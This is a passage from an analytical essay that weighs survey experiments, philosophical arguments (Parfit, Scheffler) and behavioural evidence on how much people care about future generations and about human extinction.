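One way to avoid the problem is to describe a person's suffering without offering to relieve it, since there is then no promise to doubt. Coleman and DeSteno (2024), in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, did this in the first of four experiments, which had 4,698 American participants in all. They told 399 people about Mary, who trips on her daily jog and breaks her ankle. For half of them it happened in the present year, 2022, and for the other half in 2047. People who read about the later accident felt less distressed by it, though they expected Mary to be in about as much pain. The difference in distress was small, with an effect size of d = 0.23. (The effect size d is the gap between two group averages, divided by the spread of individual answers, and researchers usually call 0.2 small.)

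In a second experiment with 672 people, Mary had trouble breathing, and the effect was similar (d = 0.28). Doubt about delivery can't explain either result. Participants might still have found Mary less real when she lived in 2047 than when she lived today, even though she was fictional in both cases.

The same 672 people then rated how much they agreed that we should value the lives of people born 25, 50 and 100 years from now equally with lives today. Those who had just imagined the future Mary agreed about half a point more on a seven-point scale (d = 0.32), although they had felt less for her. Reading three sentences about a stranger changed people's stated moral views about the next century, which suggests those views were not very firm.

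When asked whether they would treat three people now or 300 people in 50 years for a respiratory disease, participants leaned towards the three. Their average answer was 3.2 on a scale from 1 (definitely the three) to 7 (definitely the 300). Even an answer of 4, the midpoint, would have implied a discount rate of 9.2 percent a year.

In the third experiment, 2,448 people divided $20 between themselves and the Clean Air Task Force, a charity that works to reduce air pollution. The researchers carried out the decisions of five participants chosen at random, using real money. Half the participants read that donations help people alive today, and half read that they help people living 200 years from now. The first group gave $10.50 on average and the second gave $9.89, an effect size of only 0.09. Empathy was also lower in the second group, by a larger margin (d = 0.34).

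If we naively treat the ratio of the two donations as the relative weight of the two groups of people, the discount rate is 0.03 percent a year, about three hundred times lower than 9.2 percent. This comparison is unfair, partly because no participant in the donation experiment compared present people with future people, and partly because people often give about the same amount regardless of what they expect it to achieve. But both figures come from the same researchers and the same recruitment website, and either could have become the headline estimate of how much Americans discount the future.

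Coleman and DeSteno controlled for two reasons to give less to future people. They described the charity as equally effective for present and future people, and in the empathy questions they asked people to imagine a sufferer who had not yet sought treatment, so that better medicine in 200 years wouldn't matter. They didn't ask participants whether they believed a donation today could help someone's asthma in 200 years, and doubt about this could explain some of the small gap in donations. The researchers attribute the gap to lower empathy for future people, but they measured empathy after the donation, so people who had just given little may have reported less empathy to match.

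In the final experiment, with 1,179 people, some participants spent 30 seconds picturing Mary 200 years from now, including her face and the sounds she made. Their empathy was as high as that of people who read about a present-day Mary. At least part of the decline in empathy therefore seems to come from how hard it is to picture the future. If so, weak feelings about distant people are poor evidence of a considered view that those people matter less.

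### The Longtermism Beliefs Scale

Psychologists have also tried to measure concern for much later generations. For *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues took statements from popular books on longtermism, added some written by ChatGPT, and kept the seven that best measured a single attitude. One reads, "Positively influencing the long term future is a key moral priority of our time." Across six studies, 4,878 people rated such statements.

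At first nearly everyone agreed, with an average close to 6 out of 7 across the seven statements. But most people, when free to choose the time horizon, thought only about 100 years ahead, so this agreement is weaker evidence of concern for the far future than it seems. In a third study, the researchers therefore asked each of 903 people about four specified horizons, in random order: 100, 500, 1,000 and 10,000 years.

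People's first answers did not differ significantly between the groups, whether they began with a horizon of 100 years or 10,000. Agreement fell when people moved on to longer horizons, but it didn't rise when those who began with a long horizon moved on to shorter ones. The results were much the same in a fourth study, with 1,098 people and horizons of up to a million years, even though participants were told in advance that shorter or longer horizons might follow.

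The researchers regard this as a bias, which they reduced by showing all the horizons together. In their last study, 1,535 people rated their agreement with each statement on four sliders from 0 to 100. Average agreement was 79 for 1,000 years, 66 for 10,000, 58 for 100,000 and 52 for a million. About three quarters of participants gave lower scores for longer horizons.

It isn't clear that the sliders give the truer answer, because showing people four side by side strongly suggests that their answers should differ. With the same range of horizons, distance in time accounted for about 12 percent of the remaining variation in people's scores when they saw the horizons one after another, and about 45 percent when they saw them together. If someone would agree that we should protect people in 10,000 years, and lowers that answer only when a slider for 1,000 years sits next to it, the comparison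 may have revealed a ranking they already had, or they may have made one up to fill in the form.

Some of the statements are about what we can do as well as what matters. One is that people today can turn the long-term future in a better direction. Someone who cares equally about everyone who will ever live should still disagree with it for a horizon of a million years if they think nothing we do now will make a predictable difference by then. The scale was built to measure belief in our influence along with concern and responsibility, so the fall from 79 to 52 reflects both weaker concern and doubt about our influence, much as choices in a life-saving trade-off do.

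Syropoulos and colleagues count people as longtermists if their scores at every time horizon are above the sample's average for 1,000 years and don't fall as the horizon lengthens. In each of the last two studies, 23 percent of participants met this definition. If that figure is roughly right, a large minority say they care about people a million years from now as much as about people in 1,000 years. But the cut-off depends on the sample's average, and some people may simply drag every slider to the right. The researchers accept that the share may be too high for the general population.

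There is some evidence that a high score means something. After reading a short description of longtermism, 87 percent of the high scorers said they were longtermists, compared with about 56 percent of everyone else. But the label is easy to accept, since over half of the low scorers accepted it too. Scores also predicted whether people could imagine giving a tenth of their income to longtermist causes, though the relationship was weak once the researchers controlled for other attitudes. *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) reports that high scorers also show more moral concern for present-day outsiders, animals, rainforests and coral reefs. Their concern for later people seems to be part of a very wide concern, which could extend to the far future without depending on grandchildren.

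### How easily the answers change

A few minutes of argument can shift people's views on future generations, which suggests those views aren't settled. In *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) tested the effect of the philosopher William MacAskill's case for longtermism. In the first experiment, 1,033 people read four pages of his book *What We Owe the Future*, watched ten minutes of a lecture by him, or filled in an unrelated personality questionnaire. The lecture raised scores on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale (d = 0.43) and support for legal reforms to protect future people (d = 0.30). The book excerpt raised scores by less (d = 0.21) and had no clear effect on support for reform.

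In a second experiment, 969 people decided how much of a possible $10 payment to give to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work to protect humanity's long-term future. Both the lecture and the book, now followed by a short written reflection, increased donations slightly (d of about 0.2). The book no longer had a significant effect on the scale.

The scores may exaggerate the change, because some statements on the scale come from the same book as the lecture's arguments, and participants could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The donations are harder to explain that way, though a participant might still try to please the researchers by giving away money she hasn't yet received. We don't know from these experiments how long the effects last. If participants still gave more a year later, they would presumably have acquired or discovered a preference, but not if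 the effect faded within days.

An experiment in Sweden changed people's views on policy without giving them any argument for longtermism. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* (Agneman, Henriks and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,615 adults. Participants first learned how many descendants they could expect to have over the next 250 years, then divided a fixed amount of imaginary resources between people today and people in 2100, 2300 and 2500. On average, they gave the most to people today and less to each later generation. The best-fitting curve drops sharply between the present generation and all later ones, then declines more slowly, but it fit only marginally better than a constant discount rate.

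The allocations may not accurately measure how much participants care about future people, because someone who expects Swedes in 2500 to be very rich could give them nothing and still care about them as much as about anyone today. However, participants who gave more to distant generations also supported climate policies more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for age, income, education, gender and where they lived.

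Half the participants, chosen at random, did this exercise before rating four policies that would cut emissions by making flights, food, fuel and clothing more expensive. The researchers told each person roughly what a policy would cost them, based on their own spending. Those who had done the exercise first rated the policies about 0.4 points higher on a ten-point scale of support, or 15 percent of a standard deviation. The effect was significant for every policy except the one on flights. It appeared mainly among women and nonbinary participants, but the study was too small to show that men really responded differently.

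Agneman and colleagues can't tell whether the descendants or the division of resources made the difference. If it was the descendants, the exercise worked by leading participants to see strangers as family, and its effect might not extend to people who have no tie to anyone alive today. The participants also took for granted that there would be people in 2500 to receive a share, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would mind if there were none.

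## Whether people want humanity to continue

Marta may hope that people still live in her valley in 2500 without caring much how many there are or how happy they are. She might feel about humanity the way some people feel about their language. They would hate it to die out, but they don't mind that two million people speak it rather than twenty million. A want like this is satiable, since a few thousand people by the river would meet it about as well as a few billion across the planet.

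Her neighbour might have the opposite attitudes. He thinks that if there are people in 2500, their pain will matter as much as his own. But he can't see whom it would harm if nobody were ever born again, since people who never exist don't miss their lives. In a survey about saving lives now or in 500 years, he would give future people full weight, because the question is about people who will exist. Marta might give them very little weight, even though she, unlike him, would mind if humanity died out peacefully.

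### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a well-known test of how much humanity's survival matters to someone. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asks whether the difference is greater between peace and the first war or between the two wars. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the first war, where nearly all the deaths occur, but he believed the difference between the two wars is "very much greater". Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, so most of human history may still be to come.

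He expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to the enormous loss of future happiness. Others see little value in the mere sum of happiness, but care about science, art and progress towards a just world. The greatest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries. This second group doesn't need to value each future person's welfare, and might be satisfied with a fairly small population that kept making discoveries.

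Let N be the number of people alive, and suppose that losing everything that would have come after them is as bad as F deaths today. If the survivors recover, a war that kills 99 percent of people causes a loss of 0.99N. Killing the rest as well adds a loss of 0.01N + F, which is larger if F is greater than 0.98N. With eight billion people alive, anyone who judges the gap between peace and 99 percent to be the larger one is therefore treating the whole future of humanity as worth less than about 7.8 billion present lives.

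### How the public compares the outcomes

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked the public a version of Parfit's question. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and reduced the 99 percent to 80, so that recovery would seem more plausible. The lower percentage reduces the threshold for F to 0.6N, or 4.8 billion lives. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe as best and 100 percent dying as worst then said which gap was greater. The researchers counted them as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they picked the gap between 80 and 100 percent.

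The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. In the zebra version, the catastrophes killed 80 or 100 percent of the world's zebras, but no people. In the sterilisation version, they left 80 or 100 percent of people unable to have children, but killed nobody. The reminder version added text to the plain question, partly in bold type, telling participants to consider the long-term consequences, since humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but would have no future after the larger one. In the utopia version, if anyone survived, humanity would go on to live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. If everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would be lost.

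Schubert and colleagues ran all five versions with 1,251 British and 855 American adults. They ran only the plain and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
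|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% of 213 | 19% of 144 | 37% of 65 | 86% of 28 |
| Zebras | 44% of 221 | 35% of 159 | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% of 208 | 29% of 153 | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder | 50% of 193 | 39% of 147 | not asked | not asked |
| Utopia | 77% of 215 | 67% of 157 | 77% of 82 | 95% of 37 |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when they answer the plain question. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims, and so see little difference between 80 and 100 percent of humanity dying. The zebra version supports this, since people presumably feel less for individual zebras. The sterilisation version supports it less strongly, because the increase among Americans wasn't statistically significant. The zebra version also shows that someone can want a species to last without valuing the welfare of its future members, since few of those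 who thought the loss of the last zebras uniquely bad can have been thinking of the happiness of future zebras.

### What the shift between versions shows

The rise from 23 to 77 percent doesn't by itself show that people's preferences are unsettled, because the utopia version describes a much better future than most people expect. In an earlier survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people expected the future to be about as good as the present if humanity survived. The better they expected it to be, the worse they thought extinction would be (correlation 0.51). Someone with firm preferences could think that losing an ordinary future is less bad than 4.8 billion deaths, but that losing a wonderful one is worse.

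The utopia version also guarantees that the survivors recover, which the plain version leaves open. If Marta suspects that a catastrophe killing 80 percent of people would lead to the deaths of the rest within a generation, she will see little difference between the two catastrophes, however much she wants humanity to last.

The effect of the reminder is harder to reconcile with firm preferences. Apart from the point about recovery, it told people only that an extinct species has no future, which they already knew. Yet it doubled the share of both British and American adults who found extinction uniquely bad. Evidently, many of those who answered the plain question hadn't thought about the long-term future at all, rather than having judged it unimportant. The result doesn't show whether the reminder revealed a preference or created one. The reminder was also one-sided, since no version of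 the question asked people in bold type to remember the billions who would die. Participants could easily have guessed which consideration the researchers had in mind.

Each participant answered only one version, so we don't know whether those who read the reminder would give the same answer a week later. We also don't know how strongly participants felt, because they could only choose one gap or the other. If many people find the two gaps nearly equal, a slight change in how much they value the future could change a large share of their answers.

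The firmest finding is that in every version, between 78 and 92 percent of British and American adults ranked no catastrophe best and the 100 percent catastrophe worst. But people who care only about those now alive would give the same ranking, because a catastrophe that affects everyone harms more of them. This ranking is therefore no evidence that people want humanity to continue.

The researchers didn't ask the remaining participants which gap was greater. These included a third of the Oxford students who saw the plain version, some of whom may have thought extinction better than a ruined world. Even if we count everyone left out as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British share rises from 19 to 67 percent instead of from 23 to 77, so leaving them out doesn't explain the shift.

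Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might find extinction uniquely bad if they thought about it carefully. Those who did better on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were somewhat more likely to find it uniquely bad. This is only a correlation, and people who do well on such tests differ from others in many ways. The people focused on existential risk have presumably thought about extinction more than the other participants, and 86 percent of them found it uniquely bad without a reminder. But the researchers recruited them partly through the Effective Altruism Newsletter, and many had probably read Parfit's argument or something like it, so we can't infer from their answers what other people would conclude on their own.

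A quarter of the British adults and a third of the Americans who answered the utopia version still saw the greater difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying. They had just read that humanity would recover and be happy for a very long time. If they believed this, they can't be giving each future life nearly as much weight as a present one, though they may well want humanity to survive.

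### Extinction among other problems

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with a total of 2,147 people in the United States and China. Three of the studies asked whether extinction in the next 100 years would be good or bad. Between 66 and 70 percent of participants said bad, 21 to 27 percent said neither, and 7 to 9 percent said good. About a quarter of people may therefore have no clear preference against extinction, or may think that its good and bad effects cancel out. In the earlier survey by Schubert and colleagues, 78 percent called extinction bad, but that survey offered only "bad" and "not bad".

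Coleman and colleagues also asked why extinction might be bad. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to meet our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. On average, people thought extinction would be bad even without suffering. This suggests they care about more than the pain of dying, but even a painless extinction could cut short the lives of people now alive, including respondents' own children.

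The priority people give to preventing extinction depends on how they are asked. When 185 Americans considered the issue alone, 62.7 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". When 251 Americans ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes.

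People disagreed sharply about where to rank extinction, which the average doesn't show. The standard deviation of its ranks was 2.7, the largest for any of the eight issues. If everyone had ranked extinction at random, it would have been about 2.3. Many people must therefore have put extinction at or near the top, and many others at or near the bottom. Representing them all by a typical person who considers extinction a middling problem would be misleading.

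The low average rank doesn't show that people give little weight to later generations. The median American estimated a 5 percent chance of extinction this century. Five percent of eight billion is 400 million expected deaths among people alive this century, so even someone who counted only those deaths would have a strong reason to rank extinction near the top. People may doubt that prevention would work, feel a stronger duty to those already in need, or not treat a stated 5 percent as a real probability. Any of these could lower extinction's rank even among people who care about later generations.

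Two experiments suggest that people don't work out their priorities from probabilities and stakes. In one, 1,000 Americans said how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million. This lowered their median answer for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but it didn't change how they prioritised extinction against issues such as health care. In the other, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying the size of an outcome by its probability, didn't change people's priorities either.

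Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed. Neither intervention changed them, but the control groups in the two experiments differed. On the same scale from −3 to +3, the control group in the city experiment leaned slightly towards preventing extinction (+0.54), while the one in the training experiment leaned slightly towards other issues (−0.68). Unlike the reminder by Schubert and colleagues, neither intervention described the centuries that would be lost to extinction, so we can't tell whether that reminder would change people's priorities as it changed their judgments about Parfit's gaps.

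### Scheffler's argument that we depend on later people

Surveys like these can only pick up wants that people notice when asked. In *The Afterlife* (2012), lectures that became part of his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that we depend on the existence of later people without noticing it. By "afterlife" he means other people living on after one's own death.

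Scheffler imagines two catastrophes. In the doomsday scenario, you live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid destroys the Earth thirty days after your death. In the infertility scenario, which he takes from P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*, nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Everyone alive can still live to old age, and then humanity ends. We can set out his argument in three premises and a conclusion.

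1. If people learned that humanity was about to die out, many of their activities would seem less worthwhile to them.
2. Knowing that they and everyone they love will eventually die doesn't have this effect.
3. If losing one thing would do more than losing another to make our activities seem pointless, it matters more to us in that respect.
4. So in that respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love.

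Scheffler calls the prediction about people's reactions the "afterlife conjecture". It is most plausible for long-term projects. A cancer researcher knows that a cure may come only after her death and works on it anyway, but she might well stop if nobody would be there to benefit. The same goes for reforming institutions, preserving a tradition or writing for future readers. Scheffler is less certain about pleasures such as food, music and sex. In James's novel these pleasures fade too, and the government opens national porn shops to keep people interested in sex, but a novel is weak evidence of how people would actually react.

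Scheffler accepts that it would be irrational for the researcher to pursue a goal she can't achieve, but he finds it remarkable that she had such a goal in the first place, since she was working for people she would never meet. Her goal shows that some people's wants extend beyond their own deaths, but not that they would lose their sense of meaning if humanity were doomed. In an economic model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the risk of extinction always makes people more impatient, because it is better to consume before the catastrophe, whereas having children can at least partly offset the effect of individual mortality. People in a doomed world might abandon long projects out of impatience alone and still find plenty to live for.

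Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that life could keep its value and meaning in both of Scheffler's scenarios. A nurse who relieves a patient's pain has done something worthwhile whether or not anyone is alive in 2500. People in an infertile world might also find new projects, such as caring for one another and giving humanity a good ending. They would have lost something and might grieve over it, but they could still live meaningful lives while grieving.

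The comparison with our own deaths is also imperfect because we grow up knowing that we will die, whereas people in the infertility scenario learn in the middle of their lives that humanity will end. Perhaps they despair because the news is a shock. Scheffler doubts this, and expects that people who had always known they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start. He may be right, but his only evidence is that he finds the alternative hard to believe.

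People in the infertile world would also have selfish reasons for despair, since the last of them would grow old with nobody young enough to farm, run hospitals or nurse them. The doomsday scenario avoids this problem because society works normally until after your death, but your family and friends then die violently. To isolate concern for strangers, we would need a scenario in which no living person dies early and people or machines look after the last generation. People might react much more mildly to that scenario.

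Even if the prediction is correct, "matters more" might mean only that our other projects depend on humanity's survival. They also depend on oxygen, but we don't care about oxygen more than about our families. Scheffler answers that humanity's survival also matters to us for its own sake, and that we would see its end as a reason why other things had lost their point. Still, his argument concerns what our activities depend on, and we might not sacrifice much for those things. Somebody could honestly say that her work would be pointless without later generations, yet refuse to give up a year of her life to ensure that they exist.

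It also doesn't imply that each additional future person matters. The cancer researcher needs patients for her work to have a point, but she doesn't need ten billion of them. Scheffler says that few of us would respond to news of doomsday by adding up the future's joys and sufferings to decide whether its loss was bad. The surveys partly contradict him, because people judged extinction to be worse when they expected a better future. But other survey answers fit his view. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 out of 7, close to the midpoint. The same people gave an average of 6.01 when asked how strongly they felt that humanity needed to prevent its own extinction.

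### How distant an end would still matter

In his book, as quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler attributes the threat to our values to "the imminent disappearance of the race", so his argument doesn't commit him to despair over humanity's eventual end. He grants at the start of his lectures that human life will end eventually, and says that he still takes it for granted that life will go on long after he is gone. He also discusses the worry of Alvy Singer, a character in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, who as a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Alvy's worry features in the study questions of Oxford University Press' *The Afterlife*. If our activities depended on humanity lasting for ever, we should already be in despair, since the Earth won't remain habitable for ever.

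It may seem arbitrary to despair at an end in fifty years and shrug at one in a billion. A simple model, which isn't Scheffler's, shows how both reactions can make sense. Suppose a share q of the worth of each generation's activities depends on the next generation's activities being worthwhile. The last generation loses q. The generation before it loses q × q, because it depends, for a share q, on people who have themselves lost q. If n more generations follow ours, we lose

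q^(n+1)

of the worth of our activities.

If q is a half, the last generation loses half the worth of what it does, but a generation with five more after it (about 150 years) loses less than 2 percent. If q is 0.9, the last generation loses 90 percent, a generation with 150 years to go loses 53 percent, and one with 500 years to go loses 15 percent. Alvy is right only if q is exactly 1, in which case any end, however distant, makes everything pointless.

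So even if Scheffler is right about the last generation, this dependence may extend only a few centuries, and it gives Marta no reason to care whether humanity lasts ten thousand years or ten million. She might care for other reasons, such as those of Parfit's two groups. A distant end might also trouble people more if they could picture it, since many struggle to imagine even the next twenty years.

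No one seems to have tested the afterlife conjecture directly. Scheffler admits that guesses about our reactions to doomsday are "of questionable reliability and in any case impossible to verify". But researchers could get some evidence from people who already think extinction is likely. In Coleman and colleagues' first American sample, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent but the mean was 20 percent, so some people must have given very high estimates. If confidence in humanity's survival supports our sense of meaning, those people should find their work and hobbies less worthwhile than others do, even after we account for depression and general pessimism. Coleman and colleagues didn't ask participants how worthwhile they found these activities.

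For now, checking Scheffler's claim means looking at how people behave. *Valuing the "afterlife"* (2023) notes that our behaviour can make it seem that we hardly value future generations compared with present ones.

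## What people's conduct shows about their concern for the far future

Behaviour can look like better evidence than survey answers, since acting usually requires some sacrifice and answering doesn't. Readers of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argued that year about what people's behaviour reveals. Bostrom works out when developers should launch AI far more capable than humans if only the interests of people alive today count. In his simplest model, these people would live another 40 years on average without the launch and could live about 1,400 if it went well, so an immediate launch raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

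Bostrom stresses that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out factors that matter for an overall judgment. Some commenters on LessWrong, an online forum, still thought he had misdescribed the people he was reasoning for. Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want their children and humanity as a whole to survive, and that a calculation of their own welfare omits this. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom noted that Bostrom discusses people's concern for others, but only for others who are alive today.

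A commenter whom another reader calls Oliver made the fullest case that people care about the far future. He pointed out that climate regulation looks many decades ahead, and that governments expect their nuclear waste policies to contain the waste for hundreds of years. He was also sure that practically any elected politician would call it extremely bad if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. He thought policy mostly deals with the short term because the future is hard to predict. He argued that people's concern for humanity's future is strong, though not very coherent, but he didn't claim that they care about future people as much as present ones.

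Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development for the sake of people alive now, asked how anyone could test the claim that people care about the far future. "Almost every way I can think of measuring this seems to falsify it," he wrote. He cited how people manage their money, falling birth rates, the near absence of distant centuries from political debate, and the continued use of fossil fuels. He also cited the plain version of the extinction question by Schubert and colleagues, though their other versions produced very different answers. Bostrom added that governments may even be taking more from future generations than they give, since they borrow to pay for present consumption. Barnett accepted that most people have some concern for humanity's future, but doubted that it outweighs their concern about getting Alzheimer's disease or losing their parents.

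Different wants can produce the same behaviour when people hold different beliefs. Suppose Marta cares about the people of 2500. If she doubts that she can affect them, she will act only where the effect is unusually predictable. If she expects them to be rich, she won't save money for them, but she may protect things that money can't replace. If she is waiting for others to contribute, she may support a tax that everyone pays and still give nothing on her own. If instead she doesn't care about them, she will help them only when doing so also helps someone she knows.

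### Saving and giving

How people save is poor evidence of how much they care about strangers, because they mostly save for themselves and their families. Low saving also need not mean a lack of concern, since many people save too little for their own old age even though they would mind being poor at eighty. Money that people set aside for strangers in the distant future would be better evidence.

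Hardly anyone leaves money to be invested for the far future, although the returns look enormous. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen, and asked the cities to keep part of it invested for 200 years. By 1990 the two funds had grown to several million dollars.

Suppose Marta can give $100 to poor strangers now or put it in a fund that will pay out to strangers in 200 years. If the fund earns 2 percent a year above inflation, it will grow to 100 × exp(4), or about $5,460. If she weighs all strangers equally and the future strangers will be as poor as today's, she should choose the fund.

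But suppose incomes grow by 1.5 percent a year, so that the later strangers are 20 times as rich and an extra dollar does a twentieth as much good for them. Then the $5,460 does only as much good as $272 would do today, which is still better than $100. Now add a 1 percent chance each year that the fund goes bankrupt or somebody raids it. The chance that it lasts 200 years is exp(−2), or about 14 percent, and the expected benefit falls to the equivalent of $37. Marta should give the money away now, even though she gives people in 200 years the same weight as people today.

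If the yearly chance of failure were 0.3 percent, the fund would be worth about $149 and she should choose it after all. So we would need to know quite precisely what she expects of incomes and trustees before we could infer her concern for later strangers from the fact that she has no such fund. We don't know what she expects that precisely, and she probably doesn't either.

We should also compare what people spend on the far future with what they spend on strangers today, because most people spend far more on themselves and their families than on strangers of any century. Bostrom observed in the same discussion that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries. In 2024, for example, the main donor countries gave about a third of one percent of their national income in foreign aid, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. So if someone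 spends almost nothing on people in 2500, this may be largely because those people are strangers, rather than because they live in 2500. When Coleman and DeSteno compared donations to strangers now and strangers in 200 years, the amounts differed by only 61 cents.

### Falling birth rates

Women had about 2.3 children each on average in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, down from about five in the 1960s. In more than half of all countries, the figure is now below 2.1, roughly what a population needs to replace itself. *How do longtermists respond to With a Whimper*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a projection by Spears and Geruso in which fertility declines worldwide and, as a result, only 30 billion more people will ever live.

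Barnett infers from falling birth rates that people care less and less about having a posterity. But people in the 1960s are unlikely to have cared twice as much about the far future. Birth rates were higher then partly because people had less access to contraception and more reason to fear that a child would die young, and because fewer women had the education and jobs that make a large family costly. People also mostly have children because they want children, and this want need not extend past the children's lives. Even a high birth rate would therefore be weak evidence of concern for the year 2500.

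Even if a couple wanted humanity to continue, that would give them little reason to have a third child. About 130 million babies are born each year, and one more makes no noticeable difference to humanity's survival. If their want is satiable, like Marta's want for there to be people in her valley, a world of eight billion people already easily satisfies it. They might change their minds if the population fell to a few million.

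Birth rates are better evidence against a linear want for future people. Someone with such a want would have a strong reason to raise a large family, since this is one of the few dependable ways an ordinary person can add to the number of future people. But many people who could afford a large family choose a small one. Some may think they can do more good in other ways, though most have probably not considered the question.

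### Public debt and richer descendants

The objection about public debt assumes that borrowing makes later generations worse off than fairness allows. If incomes grow by 1.5 percent a year, people in 150 years will be more than nine times as rich as we are. A government that taxes them a little to pay for our pensions is moving money from richer people to poorer ones. This needn't be neglect, any more than it is when parents let their daughter take out a student loan because they expect her to earn far more than they do.

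Much of the debt also has little to do with the far future. When a government borrows from its own citizens, later generations inherit both the bonds and the taxes that pay the interest, so the debt mainly shifts money between people alive at the same time. It can still leave everyone poorer if it crowds out investment.

Government debt doesn't show whether voters borrow because they don't care about their descendants or because they expect them to be rich. The two kinds of voters should differ in how they treat things that wealth can't replace, such as a stable climate or a species. If people let these be lost as readily as they borrow money, the expectation of richer descendants can't explain their conduct.

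### Climate policy and the problem of paying alone

Barnett argues that people have failed this test on climate, since their interest in cheap fossil fuels has consistently prevailed. He slightly overstates the case when he says that emissions rise every year, because they fell in 2009 and 2020. But both were recession years, and the Global Carbon Project, a network of climate scientists, put fossil emissions in 2025 at a record of about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

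A stable climate is a public good, which means that people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. Each person therefore has a reason to let others pay, even if everyone wants the result. Suppose a country of ten million people is considering a carbon tax of $100 per person that would prevent some harm to people in 2500. If Marta, who lives there, would give up $300 to prevent that harm, she should vote for the tax. But if she pays $100 by herself, she prevents only about a ten-millionth of the harm, which is worth 0.003 cents to her, so she would rather keep the money.

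By the same arithmetic, we learn little when somebody doesn't contribute. If Marta keeps her $100, we can infer only that she values preventing the whole harm at less than $100 times ten million, or $1 billion. That limit holds for nearly everyone who has ever lived, whatever they thought about the future.

In an experiment reported in *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014), groups of players took money from a common pool, which refilled for the next group only if they left enough behind. When players decided individually, they almost always exhausted the pool, mainly because a minority took far more than their share. When the group voted on how much to take and the result bound everyone, they consistently preserved it. Someone who watched only the individual version might have wrongly concluded that most players didn't care about the next group. However, the next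 group consisted of other players in the same study, so we don't know whether a majority would vote the same way for people in 2500.

In *Cooperating with future generations*, Grodeck describes a similar dilemma involving people born more than 100 years from now. A society can adopt a carbon tax and conserve its resources, or consume as much as it can and ignore the effects. Grodeck points out that there is a dilemma only if the two generations' interests conflict. This weakens Oliver's use of climate regulation as evidence. A plan for "many decades" ahead mostly protects people alive now and their children, so people who cared about nobody else could also support it.

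Votes are also imperfect evidence of how much people care about the far future. One vote among millions almost never decides the result, so voting for a tax adds almost nothing to what a voter can expect to pay, and she can do it because it makes her feel decent. Voting may therefore overstate people's concern, whereas individual giving tends to understate it.

Even so, 51.6 percent of Swiss voters in 2021 rejected a climate law that would have raised the cost of car fuel and flights. Two years later, 59.1 percent accepted a law that set a target of net zero emissions by 2050 and relied on subsidies instead. The 2021 law would have bound the whole country, so voters couldn't complain that their neighbours would escape the levies, but they could still object that Switzerland produces a tiny share of the world's emissions and can't bind other countries. The two results suggest that a majority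 wanted to do something about the climate, but not at a moderate and visible cost to themselves. They are weak evidence of how voters weigh the year 2500, since much of the harm will come sooner.

### Burying nuclear waste

Nuclear waste is better evidence for Oliver's view than he suggested, because some governments plan for much longer than hundreds of years. In January 2025 SKB, the company responsible for Sweden's nuclear waste, began building a repository at Forsmark. It plans to bury 12,000 tonnes of spent fuel in copper capsules about 500 metres down in the bedrock, where the fuel should stay isolated for 100,000 years. The nuclear industry is paying for the repository, which SKB estimates will cost about 12 billion kronor, or roughly 1,100 kronor ($100) for each person in Sweden.

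This society's agreement to protect people in the far future is what we would expect if people cared about the far future but usually doubted their influence or waited for others to act. Both obstacles are smaller in this case. Geologists can predict how ancient bedrock will behave far better than anyone can predict politics, so there is less reason to doubt that the effort will succeed. The whole industry also has to pay, so no company needs to fear that it is paying alone.

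Self-interest may explain part of the design. Swedes alive today don't want leaks either, and a government that wants nuclear power needs an answer for voters who ask about the waste. But it is hard to explain the whole design this way, because guarded stores on the surface would probably satisfy people's concern for themselves and their children.

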